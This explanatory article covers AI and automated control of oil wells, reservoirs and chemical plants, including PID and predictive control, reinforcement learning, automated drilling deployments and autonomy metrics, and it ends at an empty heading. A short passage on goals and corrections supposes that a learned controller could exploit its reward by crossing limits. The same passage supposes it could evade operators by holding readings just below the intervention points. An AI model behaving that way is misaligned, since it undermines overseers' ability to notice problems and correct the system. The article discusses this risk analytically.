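# Autonomous AI in drilling, reservoir management and process control

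## What does it mean for AI to control a well or a plant?

Oil and gas wells, gas processing plants and chemical plants run largely under automatic control. Instruments measure temperatures, pressures, flows and levels, and computers adjust valves and pumps to bring these readings closer to target values. Engineers developed this equipment over most of a century, and the bulk of it contains no artificial intelligence. Over the past decade or so, companies and researchers have added programs that learn from data. Some of these programs now adjust a process or steer a drill bit without a person approving each step.

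"AI control" covers very different arrangements. One program suggests a temperature to an operator, who may ignore it, while another steers a well through rock thousands of feet down. Both are built from the same basic unit, the control loop.

### A control loop at work

Suppose chemicals react inside a closed vessel, called a reactor, and give off heat. Cooling water flows through a jacket around the vessel, and a valve sets how much. The operators want the contents at 80 °C. This is the setpoint, the temperature, pressure or other value that a controller has to hold. A sensor measures the temperature, and the controller compares the reading with the setpoint and adjusts the valve. The new flow of water changes the temperature, the sensor measures it again, and the cycle repeats. This is a closed loop, in which the system takes measurements, calculates a response and carries it out without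 a person approving each action.

Suppose the raw material arrives warmer than usual and the reactor climbs to 82 °C. If the cooling-water valve opens too little, the reactor keeps heating. If it opens too far, the temperature drops below 80 °C, the valve closes again, and the temperature starts to swing. Choosing the right opening is harder because the water takes time to cool the vessel, so the latest reading does not yet reflect the valve's latest move.

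Most controllers in the chemical industry settle the matter with a formula known as PID, for proportional, integral and derivative. In words, Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, give it as:

valve position = normal position + Kp × error + Ki × accumulated error + Kd × rate of change of the error

The error is the measured temperature minus the setpoint, and the three K's are constants that an engineer tunes. Say the valve normally stands 40% open and Kp is 5 percentage points per degree. An error of 2 degrees then opens the valve by 10 points, to 50%. This proportional term alone cannot return the temperature to the setpoint, because the extra opening disappears along with the error while the warm feed still needs extra cooling. The accumulated term adds up the error over time and keeps the valve further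 open after the error has gone. The last term depends on how fast the temperature is changing, and most plants leave it out.

Reactors often use two control loops, one inside the other. A slow outer loop measures the reactor temperature and calculates a setpoint for the jacket, and a faster inner loop moves the water valve to meet it. A program can therefore control a plant by writing setpoints for the loops below it, without commanding the valves directly. *OperAItor* (2026) studies an AI agent that works this way in a simulated chemical plant. The agent may change permitted setpoints, the production rate and the state of standby equipment, but it cannot command a valve directly, and a protective layer can still replace the resulting command before it reaches the plant.

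### Prediction and learning

A PID formula responds to errors that have already appeared. It also cannot directly enforce a limit such as a maximum temperature, so the engineer has to tune the constants to keep the reactor away from that limit.

Model predictive control does both jobs explicitly, by repeatedly solving for the best next moves with a mathematical model of the process. At each step the program takes the current measurements and searches for the sequence of valve moves with the lowest total penalty over a fixed stretch of future time. The penalty might be distance from the setpoint plus energy used. The program considers only sequences that stay within the limits in the model. It carries out only the first move, then measures again and repeats the search. With a sensor on the feed line, it could open the cooling valve before the warm material had heated the reactor.

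The drawback of model predictive control is that it depends on a model of the plant. A poor model leads to poor control moves, and a very detailed one may take too long to solve while the plant is running. Skogestad, in *Plantwide process control*, a set of lectures on how engineers arrange the controllers of a whole plant, observes that the method dates from the 1970s and that the expected growth in its use never came. Its main users are still refineries and petrochemical plants, where it usually sits on top of PID loops.

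Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to maximise a numerical reward. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a process reduced to a small grid of temperatures and concentrations. From a medium temperature, the action "high coolant" leads to a low temperature nine times in ten; otherwise, a disturbance leaves the temperature unchanged. By trying actions and collecting the results, the program builds a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state it may meet.

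The two methods are closely related. Brandner and Lucia point out that the cost minimised in predictive control is the reward of reinforcement learning with its sign reversed. The methods differ in timing, because predictive control searches for an answer at every step of live operation, whereas reinforcement learning does most of the searching during training and the trained policy then needs only a quick evaluation.

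Skogestad doubts that machine learning suits process control at all, because it needs a lot of data and can start only once the plant is running. Brandner and Lucia accept much of this reasoning, since engineers can rarely run enough experiments on a working plant. They instead train the program on a simulated reactor and let it choose only the settings of an existing operating recipe and of the PID loops beneath it. The program then has far fewer decisions to learn, and engineers can still understand the result.

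The line between ordinary automation and AI is partly a matter of convention. *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), a study by the risk-management firm DNV for Norway's offshore safety regulator, collected the definitions in use and found some broad enough to include ordinary simulation models. In common usage, a PID loop is conventional automation and a policy learned by trial and error is AI. Predictive control usually counts as conventional if it uses an engineer's own equations, but would not if it used a learned model.

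### Why these industries automated early

Plants already had nearly all the equipment needed for AI control when AI was introduced. Large plants run on hundreds of simple control loops, and the techniques for linking them go back to the 1930s. *The Future Internet of Things and Security of its Control Systems* (2016) traces the hardware from devices driven by compressed air to the first freely programmable digital systems in 1969, which mostly reproduced the same proportional-integral-derivative (PID) functions. Their modern successor is the plant control system, the computers that read a plant's sensors and move its valves in normal operation. A learning program can take its measurements from that system and send setpoints back through it, but faults in the system also affect the program. According to the same paper, half of a typical plant's PID loops perform worse within six months.

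Keeping people on site is expensive and sometimes dangerous. In *Autonomous systems*, Isaksson and Gamer, who work for the equipment maker ABB, describe the company's automated start-up sequence at Aasta Hansteen, a gas field 300 km off Norway. The sequence saves operators about 5,000 clicks and up to ten hours. It is an older kind of automation that encodes what engineers had learned over years of running platforms. Isaksson and Gamer also expect some industrial sites to reach high autonomy before self-driving cars do, because a plant is fenced off and its staff have safety training. On drilling rigs, Fortune (2025) reports, technology is gradually replacing the hardest and riskiest jobs, and crews increasingly watch screens in data vans.

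Regulation has also played a part. A plant with major hazards normally has a safety instrumented system, a separate system of sensors, logic and valves that forces the process to a safe state when a limit is crossed. Markussen and colleagues explain that because this system backs up the ordinary control system, Norwegian rules place comparatively light requirements on ordinary control software, and AI can be introduced there more easily than in the safety system itself.

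Even a plant with many sensors may lack useful data, because it produces plenty of records of normal operation but very few of accidents. Himmel, Matschek and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes*, add that old records may no longer match the plant, since equipment fouls, ages and is redesigned. A learning controller is therefore likely to have the least evidence about the conditions in which a mistake would do the most harm.

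AI control came to drilling later than to plants. According to Transport Topics' *AI Promises Faster Oil Drilling and More US Crude Supply*, the oil industry long used AI only for back-office work, such as evaluating seismic surveys, and left drilling to people.

### Who approves the action

In advisory mode, the system recommends an action and a person carries it out. In a supervised closed loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. In unsupervised operation, nobody routinely watches. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) uses the common labels "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" for the human role in these three modes.

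One installation can move between these arrangements within an hour. *Shadow operator* (2023) describes a training system for people who run air separation plants, which split air into its component gases. On request, the software recommends the next value for every variable the trainee can adjust, and the trainee can also give it full control. In one run, a trainee changed a flow too sharply, a monitored reading shot up, and the trainee passed control to the software. The reading kept rising for a while because the process responds slowly, but the software then brought it back to normal and returned control to the trainee. This return of control is a handoff, the passing of control from an automated system to a person, whether planned or not.

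Transport Topics describes a full-scale example in drilling, where a program from the software firm Corva ran a distant rig by satellite link. A manager involved estimated that the program would spare the driller about 5,000 commands on one well. A driller was still responsible, so this was a supervised closed loop. But the manager added, "Now you can use your brain power for something else", and a driller who does so is no longer supervising very closely.

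Companies and researchers use the word "autonomous" in different senses. *Autonomous Operations*, from the control-system maker Yokogawa, reserves the top level of its scale for plants in which people have no operating role. *Where automation ends and truly autonomous drilling begins* (Akkaoui, 2026), written for the oilfield services company SLB, applies the word to drilling systems that coordinate the whole job while a driller oversees them. It acknowledges that many products sold as autonomous still depend on fixed workflows or human supervision. Rodica Mihai of the Norwegian research institute NORCE, interviewed by the Norwegian regulator Havtil, uses the word for a system that can make its own decisions in complex situations instead of following predefined rules. By her definition, a simple level controller on an unmanned platform is not autonomous even though nobody watches it, while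 a drilling program that makes such decisions is autonomous even if a driller supervises it. A claim of autonomy may therefore refer to how capable a system is or to how closely people supervise it, which are separate facts.

### Goals and corrections

A controller trained by reinforcement learning is goal-directed in a limited but important sense. Its designers specify a reward, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over time. The controller needs no desires or understanding for this, but its behaviour follows the reward as written, even where that differs from what the designers intended.

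Suppose the reward is one point for each tonne of product, minus ten points for each crossing of a temperature limit. A policy that crosses the limit once and produces twelve extra tonnes scores two points more than one that stays below it, so training will favour the crossing. Brandner and Lucia note that reinforcement learning in practice mostly handles limits as penalties like this. In the standard form of predictive control, by contrast, a limit is a separate condition, and extra product cannot make up for breaking it. A PID loop also has a target, but it follows a fixed formula, so an engineer can work out its response in advance.

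A controller is correctable when people can stop it, redirect it or give it a new goal in time to matter, and when it does not work against the correction. An off switch alone is not enough. Operators usually intervene with an override, which replaces the automated system's action or mode with their own. Markussen and colleagues warn that an override running on the same hardware as the AI is not an independent safeguard. They also stress that someone must first notice the problem, and a program may raise no alarm under conditions absent from its training.

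Shutting equipment down can be dangerous. A safe state is one in which operators can hold the process without the danger increasing, and some equipment must keep running to stay in that state. Floating rigs, for example, may rely on computer-controlled thrusters to stay above the well and on ballast systems to stay level. If the normal controller fails, another has to take over.

The requirement that a controller not work against correction is relevant even to a program that runs valves, because a controller can work against correction without intending to. If interventions reduce reward during training, a policy can score better by keeping readings just short of the levels at which operators step in, whether or not the process is running properly.

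### Three speeds, and what cannot be undone

The time available for a correction depends on how fast physical conditions change, which in a plant ranges from seconds to hours. A diagram in Control Global (2011), a trade magazine, puts basic control loops at seconds, the supervisory layer above them at minutes and local economic optimisation at about an hour. The basic loops act too quickly for a person to approve every valve movement.

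A well changes over minutes to days while it is being drilled. Akkaoui mentions a Middle Eastern field where drilling the section inside the reservoir used to take more than seven days. Mihai warns that problems can develop so fast that they become serious before operators understand what the system is doing.

Reservoirs, the underground rock formations that hold the oil and gas, respond over months to decades. In *Petroleum production optimization*, Foss, Knudsen and Grimstad give decisions about new wells and fluid injection a planning horizon of one to five years, and note that conditions around a conventional well barely change from one day to the next. But in a thin layer of oil beneath a large cap of gas, opening a well's valve further can draw the gas down towards the well within hours. The gas then takes up processing capacity and severely cuts oil production.

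Each setting has its irreversible actions, meaning actions whose effects nobody can undo at acceptable cost:

- **In a plant:** a pump feeds too much of a reactive chemical into a vessel. Operators can stop the pump, but they cannot readily take the chemical back out of the mixture, and it may go on to release more heat than the cooling system can remove.
- **In a well:** the drilling fluid reaches a pressure that cracks the surrounding rock. The crew can lower the pressure and try to plug the crack, but the rock does not regain its original strength.
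- **In a reservoir:** years of water injection in the wrong place push water past the oil and leave some of it stranded where no affordable well will reach it.

A slow process is not necessarily easier to correct than a fast one. Engineers can debate an injection plan for weeks before anyone opens a valve, but evidence that the plan was wrong may take years to appear, and by then the water is already in the rock. In a chemical reactor, the evidence appears within seconds or minutes, but a person may not be able to respond before the chemical reacts.

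## How much of drilling do AI systems control?

A crew drills a well by turning a bit on the end of a string of pipe while pumping drilling fluid, called mud, down through the pipe and back up around it. People have to decide how hard to push the bit, how fast to turn it, where to point it and how much pressure to keep in the well. Traditionally, a driller on the rig sets the weight on the bit, the rotation and the pumps, a directional driller steers, and geologists choose which layer of rock to follow. On a few wells, software has made nearly all of these decisions over a long section. More often, it makes one or two of them and the crew makes the rest.

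### How software steers the bit

Many modern wells go straight down, then curve and run horizontally through the rock that holds the oil. The older way to drill the curve uses a motor with a slight kink behind the bit. While the whole pipe rotates, the kink points in every direction in turn, so the well runs roughly straight. To curve the well, the driller stops rotating the pipe and points the kink in the chosen direction while the motor turns only the bit. Drillers call this sliding. JPT, the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), lists deciding when to rotate, when to slide and for how long among the directional driller's most important tasks. A newer tool, the rotary steerable system, pushes or points the bit sideways while the whole pipe keeps turning.

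Automated steering begins with sensors behind the bit, which record its inclination (angle from the vertical) and azimuth (compass direction). On most rigs, this information reaches the surface as pressure pulses in the mud, a method that Drilling Contractor (2018) describes as part of an automated rig's communications. Data from the bottom of the well can take up to ten minutes to arrive, according to SLB's *What's Under the Hood*.

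The software calculates the bit's location from these angles and the length of pipe in the hole, because no instrument measures it directly. Over a straight stretch of length L at an angle θ from the vertical, the bit moves L × cos θ deeper and L × sin θ sideways. Drilling 100 ft at 60 degrees therefore moves it 50 ft down and 87 ft sideways. Small errors accumulate, so a steady error of one degree in a horizontal section puts the well about 17 ft too high or too low after 1,000 ft.

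The software then compares the estimated position and direction with the well plan and chooses a command. For a rotary steerable system, the command sets the direction in which the tool pushes and the share of the time it spends pushing. One way to choose the command is model predictive control. *Autonomous Directional Drilling With Rotary Steerable Systems* (2019) applies this method with a model of how the hole grows as the bit advances.

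The command travels down the well to the tool as a downlink, a coded pattern of changes in the mud flow. Directional drillers used to send downlinks by hand, and Whitfield (2025) reports in *Automated systems steer wells to better paths, and with optimized execution* that a full cycle of measuring, deciding and commanding could take several minutes. Automation removes the wait for a person, but not the time the signal takes to pass through the mud.

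New measurements show whether the well has curved as expected, and the cycle repeats. SLB's system includes a separate program that detects and corrects departures from the plan. JPT's *New Papers Show Automated, Autonomous Drilling Systems Headed in Right Direction* reports that SLB designed it to cope with interrupted signals and to avoid responding too strongly to unexpected events.

Because the link to the surface is so slow, engineers have also moved part of the control loop into the tool. JPT's *Level 3 Automation Achieved in Rotary-Steerable-System Downhole Control* describes an SLB tool that receives a target curve, such as 9 degrees per 100 ft, before it leaves the base. Its controller uses this figure and the drilling speed to keep updating the target inclination. At 50 ft an hour, for example, the target rises by 4.5 degrees an hour. An inner loop then adjusts the tool's steering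 push to follow the target. The tool can change its push within a minute, and the directional driller can still send corrections.

Until recently this mode worked only once the well had tilted 10 degrees, because the measurements are less accurate near the vertical. In 2024 SLB added a mode that starts the curve from a vertical hole. Over 21 field runs it cut the number of downlinks by an average of 33%. Directional drillers working by hand had averaged 4.8 downlinks for this stretch, so the mode eliminated one or two commands per well section. All of this is feedback control of a kind familiar to plant engineers and requires no machine learning, although companies often sell it as part of an AI system.

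The work is therefore divided by speed. In JPT's *Drilling Automation and Innovation* (2026), a remote centre replans the well's path, a computer on the rig manages the drilling settings, and the tool steers from minute to minute. This affects how people can correct the system. A driller can stop the well from going further in the wrong direction by lifting the bit off the bottom, but giving the tool a new direction requires another downlink.

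### Following the rock

Steering a well along its planned path is useful only if the plan is right. Engineers base the plan on surface surveys and data from nearby wells, but the oil-bearing layer may turn out to be thinner or several feet higher than expected. Geosteering means changing the planned path during drilling in response to the rock encountered.

Some of the sensors for this work measure how well the surrounding rock conducts electricity, since salt water conducts and oil does not. Software then looks for the arrangement of rock layers that best fits the readings, a calculation called inversion. Whitfield explains that in ordinary geosteering, geologists interpret the data, revise the plan and pass it to the directional driller. SLB's autonomous version, added in 2024, does all of this itself.

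A geosteering program controls more of drilling than automated steering does, because it can also change the planned path. Automated steering works towards a path that people have chosen, and anyone can compare the well with that path. If a geosteering program misidentifies the rock layers, the well may follow its plan perfectly and still be in the wrong rock.

SLB used the system in Ecuador in 2024 to drill a 2,392 ft horizontal section for the company Shaya. The system changed the trajectory 25 times, about once every 96 ft, and averaged 22 seconds for each interpretation and decision. SLB reports that the well became one of the country's best producers. The same technology made four changes in a well off Malaysia, each in under 20 seconds, and kept the well within 3 m of the base of a thin sand layer, according to SLB's *Major operator drills Asia's first well section delivered with autonomous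 geosteering*.

These decision times are much shorter than drilling requires. At 50 ft an hour, the bit advances about four inches in 22 seconds. A geologist would often have time to check a proposed change before the tool received it, so leaving the geologist out is more a choice about cost and convenience than a physical necessity.

Researchers have also applied reinforcement learning to geosteering, at least in simulation. *Geosteering Robot Powered by Multiple Probabilistic Interpretation and Artificial Intelligence* describes a program that keeps hundreds of likely interpretations of the rock and updates them with each new measurement. A learned policy weighs immediate gains against later ones and recommends one steering decision. Each decision takes about four seconds, while the benchmark contest allowed two minutes per stand of pipe.

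### Weight, rotation and pressure

Rigs have long had an autodriller, a conventional controller that lowers the pipe to hold a setpoint such as the weight on the bit. The driller chooses the setpoint. Predictive Drilling, a product of the rig contractor Nabors and the software firm Corva, makes that choice instead. This is the program Transport Topics found running a distant rig by satellite link.

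According to Hart Energy, the program evaluates the most recent 250 ft of drilling, simulates the effect of different settings and picks values for rotation speed, weight on the bit and differential pressure, which indicates how hard the motor in the well is working. By default, drilling speed counts for 70% of the score. Using less energy to break a given amount of rock counts for 20%, and using less energy for rotation counts for 10%. Users can change these percentages, and separate filters guard against damaging vibration.

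Corva first sold the program as an adviser, but distracted drillers often failed to use its advice, so the company closed the loop. JPT's *Drilling Automation Delivers More Gas in Less Time at Fenix Project*, about wells off Argentina, describes a more gradual change, in which crews begin in advisory mode and hand over more of the work as they gain confidence.

Predictive Drilling runs in the cloud, and connection delay limits what it can do. William Fox, who manages the product, describes the effects of this delay in *Deploying cloud-based drilling automation* (Fox, 2026). With a round trip of five to seven seconds, the program adjusts settings about as promptly as an attentive driller. At 15 seconds it may respond too late when a pipe joint catches in the hole, at 30 seconds it handles thin alternating layers of rock poorly, and at 60 seconds most closed-loop control becomes impractical.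 Local controllers on the rig react 25 to 30 times a second, so Fox recommends keeping them beneath the cloud program.

The driller also sets limits on the program in the rig's control system, which rejects any remote setpoint outside them. If communication fails, control should return to the driller immediately.

Pressure presents a different problem. The mud has to press on the rock hard enough to keep underground fluids out, but not so hard that the rock cracks. Three things add up to the pressure at the bottom:

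bottom pressure = weight of the mud column + friction from pumping + back-pressure at the surface

Suppose fluid enters a well when the pressure inside falls below 5,400 pounds per square inch (psi), and the rock cracks when it rises above 5,800. The mud column supplies 5,200 psi, friction 300 and back-pressure 100, for a safe total of 5,600. When the crew stops the pumps to add another length of pipe, the friction disappears, the total falls to 5,300 and fluid begins to flow in. Drillers call this a kick, and an uncontrolled kick can become a blowout.

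Managed pressure drilling prevents the pressure drop by sealing the top of the well and sending the returning mud through an adjustable valve called a choke. As the pumps slow, the choke closes until back-pressure reaches 400 psi, so the total pressure stays at 5,600 psi. With an automated choke, the crew no longer has to make these continuous adjustments. Much of this automation is conventional control based on a model of the flow, but machine learning can help by spotting early signs of a kick.

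BP used automated drilling with managed pressure in October 2025 at its Atlantis field in the US Gulf, in 7,000 ft of water. Ann Davies, the company's senior vice president for wells, told JPT in *BP Optimizes 'On the Go' Using Automated Drilling Through MPD* that the technology worked reliably on its first run. She said full closed-loop automation was the eventual goal, which implies that this well did not reach it. She put the accuracy of BP's early kick detection at about 90% but did not say how many of the errors were missed kicks and how many were false alarms. The split matters to a crew because a missed kick can endanger the rig, while frequent false alarms lead people to ignore the warning.

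Halliburton, another large oilfield service company, has combined pressure control with whole-rig automation. Ocean News' *Halliburton and Eni Deploy Closed-Loop Drilling Automation in Deepwater Indonesia* reports that an exploration well for the Italian company Eni was the first in the Asia-Pacific region to use this combination.

### Where companies have used it

Fully automated steering of a commercial well section dates back at least to 2019, when a program steered a section in the Norwegian North Sea through two curved intervals and the straight one between them. *Fully Automated Directional Drilling is Now a Reality* reports that the program computed and sent every steering command, and that the engineers watching from shore could override it but did not need to.

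SLB has used such systems more widely since it introduced its Neuro software in 2022. That year an operator in the Middle East used it to drill a 2,500 ft curve and a 5,400 ft horizontal section. Whitfield reports one downlink for every 258 ft of the horizontal section, or about 21 in all, and 36% more distance between downlinks than on nearby wells. SLB's *Autonomous directional drilling boosts ROP by 13%* describes this as 36% fewer downlinks, but 36% more distance would mean only about 26% fewer.

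SLB's best-known case is a section drilled for the Norwegian company Equinor at the Peregrino C platform off Brazil. SLB (2024) announced that 99% of the 2.6 km section was drilled under autonomous control. One program handled the pipe, another managed drilling at the bottom of the hole and a third steered. In 2024 SLB followed with a campaign of 12 wells containing sharp curves, in which human crews tried to beat the software's results from the first two wells. JPT's *SLB Celebrates a 99% Autonomously Drilled Well Section for Equinor* also describes an SLB project with the Kuwait Oil Company.

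Halliburton has gone furthest in joining the separate loops. In February 2025, Halliburton (2025) announced a Norwegian well for Equinor on which steering, mud hydraulics and rig equipment ran as one system, using software from the Norwegian firm Sekal. In March 2026 it added automated geosteering on a well for ExxonMobil off Guyana. A sensor that can map boundaries up to 225 ft away supplied the geological data, and the system steered within the reservoir while controlling the pumps and the rig.

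Halliburton (2026) reports that the reservoir section in Guyana finished about 15% ahead of plan. Tripping (pulling the pipe out of the hole or running it back in) took about a third less time. About 470 m of the well lay in the reservoir. The trade magazine *Offshore* adds that the driller did not have to intervene at the controls during this section. Teams of drillers, geologists and automation specialists still exchanged feedback throughout the project. Halliburton bought Sekal the following month. JPT's *Halliburton Acquires Sekal To Expand Drilling Automation Portfolio* reports that more than 1,300 wells have been drilled with Sekal's software, but that figure covers all Sekal's products, not only closed-loop steering.

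Corva's is the largest closed-loop deployment among these by number of wells, but it controls less of the job. Fox reports that it had been used on more than 310 wells and 3 million ft by June 2026, all with automated drilling settings but not necessarily automated steering.

On ExxonMobil's automated rigs in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico, a person still directs the robots. *Exxon turns to automated drilling in the Permian* (Dang, 2026) describes a contractor in a small office on the rig who uses a screen to operate robotic arms that lift and connect the pipe. This moves people off the rig floor, where about a third of significant drilling injuries occur. Exxon had two such rigs in August 2026, out of more than 30 in the basin, and plans to convert half the fleet by 2028. According to RBN Energy's *Q2 2026 Earnings Calls* (2026), Exxon separately reports "AI-driven drilling optimization"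 in the Permian, supported by a remote centre in Houston. Optimisation software may advise a crew or write the setpoints itself, and the term could describe either.

The Abu Dhabi national oil company, ADNOC, has connected far more rigs to AI without letting it control them. Its platform, built with SLB, covers more than 120 rigs. It collects their data, flags possible problems and presents the results to engineers, who decide what to do. ADNOC (2026) says the platform lets each engineer support two to three times as many rigs. This changes supervision even though the software does not steer the drilling, because each rig gets a smaller share of an engineer's attention. ADNOC has also tried automated steering in a separate offshore project. According to Carpenter, geosteering software in that project passes a projected path to a steering program, which also checks for collisions with existing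 wells.

### How much faster, and compared with what?

Companies usually measure success by rate of penetration, the speed at which the bit advances. Several of the figures come from SPE conference papers written by employees of the companies involved.

| Where | Reported gain in speed | Compared with | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East, 2022 | 13% | nearby wells | SLB, in its case study |
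| Peregrino C, Brazil, five wells | 60% | not specified | SLB |
| Kuwait, one 16-inch section | 92% | field average | SLB and Kuwait Oil Company, paper SPE 216690, in JPT |
| 12-well campaign, 2024 | 25% and 48% | advisory mode and average manual drilling | SLB, paper SPE/IADC 223649, in JPT |
| Middle East, thin carbonate reservoir | 98% | nearby wells | SLB, in Akkaoui |
| Permian Basin | 20% | human-led drilling | Halliburton, paper SPE/IADC 223824, in JPT |
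| Delaware Basin, early wells | 36% | not specified | Nabors and Corva, in Hart Energy |
| More than 310 wells, to June 2026 | 10–15% | manual control of the autodriller | Corva, in Fox |

The range is wide partly because the baselines differ. A field average may include old wells, weaker crews and different equipment, so beating it by 92% does not mean the software is nearly twice as fast as a good driller. The 12-well campaign is more informative because it separates advice from control. If both figures refer to comparable wells, advice alone raised speed by about 18% over manual drilling, and letting the software carry out its own decisions added another 25%.

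Other changes often accompany the software. The rig contractor Helmerich & Payne (H&P) reported that drilling time in the Haynesville Shale fell from 196 to 139 hours per well after it introduced automated slides. But Whitfield notes that H&P had also recommended a gentler curve for those wells, which were the third and fourth on a site where the first two had already shown what to expect. Results can also shrink with scale, as Corva's did, from 36% in early use to 10–15% over hundreds of wells. The later figure is the better guide to what an ordinary rig might gain, though it also comes from the seller.

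### What "percent autonomy" counts

SLB's 99% figure for Brazil is the share of the section's length drilled under autonomous control. SLB's *O&G industry's first fully autonomously drilled section* gives that length as 2,695.5 m, so about 27 m fell outside autonomous control. The figure does not measure how many decisions the system made, how closely the crew watched it, or how difficult the remaining 27 m were.

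Autonomy percentages don't all measure the same thing, so two systems with the same score may have little in common. A Nabors product manager told Hart Energy that Predictive Drilling can run up to 85% of the time, with planned shutdowns for certain procedures. SLB also reported 85% autonomy for the first two wells of its 2024 campaign, but JPT's account gives no definition.

John de Wardt, a drilling consultant, began work on a better measure of autonomy because people were using "autonomous" loosely, as he explained in JPT's *What You Need To Know About Automation vs Autonomy*. He and colleagues including Cayeux and Mihai published the result in *Taxonomy Describing Levels of Autonomous Drilling Systems*. It scores a system on traits such as the complexity of its surroundings, its handling of risk and its ability to replan. Like Mihai's definition, the taxonomy allows a system to be autonomous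 while working with people.

A count of interventions would be more useful for judging how far crews can rely on the software. Among these deployments, a count was reported only for the 2019 Norwegian section and the Guyana reservoir section, and both counts were zero. SLB reported "far fewer" interventions in its 2024 campaign, but JPT's summary gives no number, and Corva's account of 310 wells gives no rate. A zero from a single section is weak evidence because even if crews had to step in on one section in three, two-thirds of sections would still have no interventions, and companies are more likely to publicise those.

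Downlink counts do not show how often a person disagreed with the system. A downlink is a command to the downhole tool, and the software may have sent it. Fewer downlinks can also mean smoother steering or a more capable tool.

### What stays with people

People still choose the objective and the limits. Whitfield explains that H&P and the operator give H&P's steering software the targets, the sharpest permitted curve, the distance the well may stray and any zones where the driller must not slide. Ryan Carroll of SLB told an industry conference that staff now spend more time discussing whether the software should behave aggressively or conservatively (Whitfield, 2026, *AI still requires human expertise to close the loop, says industry panel*).

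People also have to resolve conflicts between programs. Akkaoui describes a rig on which one program raises the drilling speed while another steers to correct the well's direction. The bit advances too fast for the steering to work, and broken rock builds up around the pipe, which may then get stuck. The driller has to limit the first program, check that the second does not become too cautious and perhaps clean the hole by hand. An integrated system like the one in Guyana is meant to resolve such conflicts automatically. However, Carroll points out that the programs often come from different companies and have no standard way to exchange information.

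Alex Genthon, who coordinates directional drillers at the contractor MS Directional, doubts that software can match an experienced driller's anticipation. He told Whitfield that a driller may expect trouble 500 ft ahead even when the numbers look normal, whereas automation depends on the rules and data it receives. He also objected to the label "AI", saying that "nothing's really AI, per se" in the directional drilling products he knew. Sensors that map rock boundaries 225 ft away can give some advance warning, but only of features they can detect. Todd Fox, a product director at H&P, gives the example of an unexpected fault that lets water into the well. Records from neighbouring wells may not show it, and people then have to decide whether to change the plan or drill ahead.

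De Wardt worries most about data quality. He cited a 2014 study of six rigs in which about 24% of the drilling data were inaccurate, including measurements of torque and of the volume of mud in the tanks. Crews use the tank volume to recognise a kick, so a faulty reading can mislead both people and software. The study is old, and the industry has since issued guidance on sensors, but de Wardt considers the data still too poor for automation and AI. He called the idea that the system could take on liability for the well "dreaming too much", and expects people to keep supervisory control and remain accountable.

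Supervision also depends on whether the crew understands what the software is doing. Fox describes a program that lowers the weight on the bit to protect the bit from shocks. A driller who sees only the unused weight concludes that the program is performing badly. Several operators now require the software to display a reason for every automated action. Without one, crews may switch the system off, and Fox finds that they often make up their minds within the first few lengths of pipe.

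## How do learning controllers run process plants?

Much of the software that steers wells involves little or no learning. Process plants offer clearer examples of programs that learned a control policy by trial and error and now operate valves on their own. The best documented one controls part of a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, where the chemical company ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. It uses Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), a reinforcement learning method that Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

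Factorial kernel dynamic policy programming is named after its parts. Dynamic policy programming is the learning rule, the kernel lets the program apply what it has learned to similar situations, and "factorial" refers to how the method splits up decisions about several valves.

### Learning in about thirty trials

Reinforcement learning programs may need millions of attempts to master a computer game, according to ISA's *case study ai based autonomous control*. A plant cannot run nearly that many, so the developers wanted a method that learns from very few.

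Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, tested an earlier version, without the factorial part, on three connected water tanks. Water runs from the top tank through the middle one to the bottom one, and the program has to keep the bottom tank 30% full by moving a valve that feeds the top. Every two seconds it picks one of five moves: close the valve by 3 or 1 percentage points, leave it alone, or open it by 1 or 3. Each step earns a reward:

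reward = 0.1 × (30 − |level − 30|)

The program earns 3 points when the level is exactly 30%, 2 points when it is ten percentage points off, and nothing when the tank is empty. The task is difficult because water takes time to reach the bottom tank.

The program's policy gives each of the five moves a probability in every situation. After each trial the program revises these probabilities. The obvious revision is to switch entirely to whichever move has done best so far, but after a handful of trials the apparent best may be a fluke. Azar, Gómez and Kappen (2010), in *Dynamic Policy Programming*, dealt with this by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the new policy departs from the old one:

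adjusted reward = reward − (1/η) × Σ π(a) × log[π(a) / π_old(a)]

Here π(a) is the probability that the new policy gives to move a in the current situation, π_old(a) is the probability under the old policy, and the sum runs over all the moves. This sum, the relative entropy or Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The constant η sets how heavy the penalty is, with a small η making change expensive. The best policy under this adjusted reward has a simple form:

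new probability of a move ∝ old probability × exp(η × estimated value of the move)

The estimated value is the immediate reward plus a discounted estimate of the rewards that follow. Suppose three moves start out equally likely and have estimated values of 2, 1 and 0. With η = 1, their new probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. With η = 0.1, they are 37%, 33% and 30%, so the policy barely changes. The next round starts from the new policy.

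Azar and colleagues turned this into a rule that keeps a score for every move and adds to it each round. They proved that the performance loss depends on the average of the estimation errors over all rounds, whereas the usual guarantees for comparable methods depend on the largest errors. Random errors tend to cancel in an average, so one misleading trial has less effect.

The penalty limits how much the policy changes between rounds of training. It does not limit how the policy moves the valves, so a series of small changes can still produce a policy that works a valve very abruptly. In the water-tank experiment, the trained program opened the valve fully at the start and began closing it well before the level reached 30%.

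Azar and colleagues' basic rule needs a separate score for every combination of situation and move, but a set of continuous sensor readings almost never repeats exactly. The program therefore uses a kernel, a formula for how similar two situations are, to estimate a move's value from similar situations it has already encountered. This takes more computation as readings and data accumulate, so Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020) used a faster approximation of the kernel for a simulated chemical plant in *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*.

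They also split the choice of action into a separate choice for each valve. If each of four valves has five possible moves, scoring every combination takes 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 scores, while scoring each valve's moves separately takes 4 × 5 = 20. The difference grows with every valve added, but a program that scores valves separately could miss a combination that works only when two valves move together.

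### What thirty trials leave out

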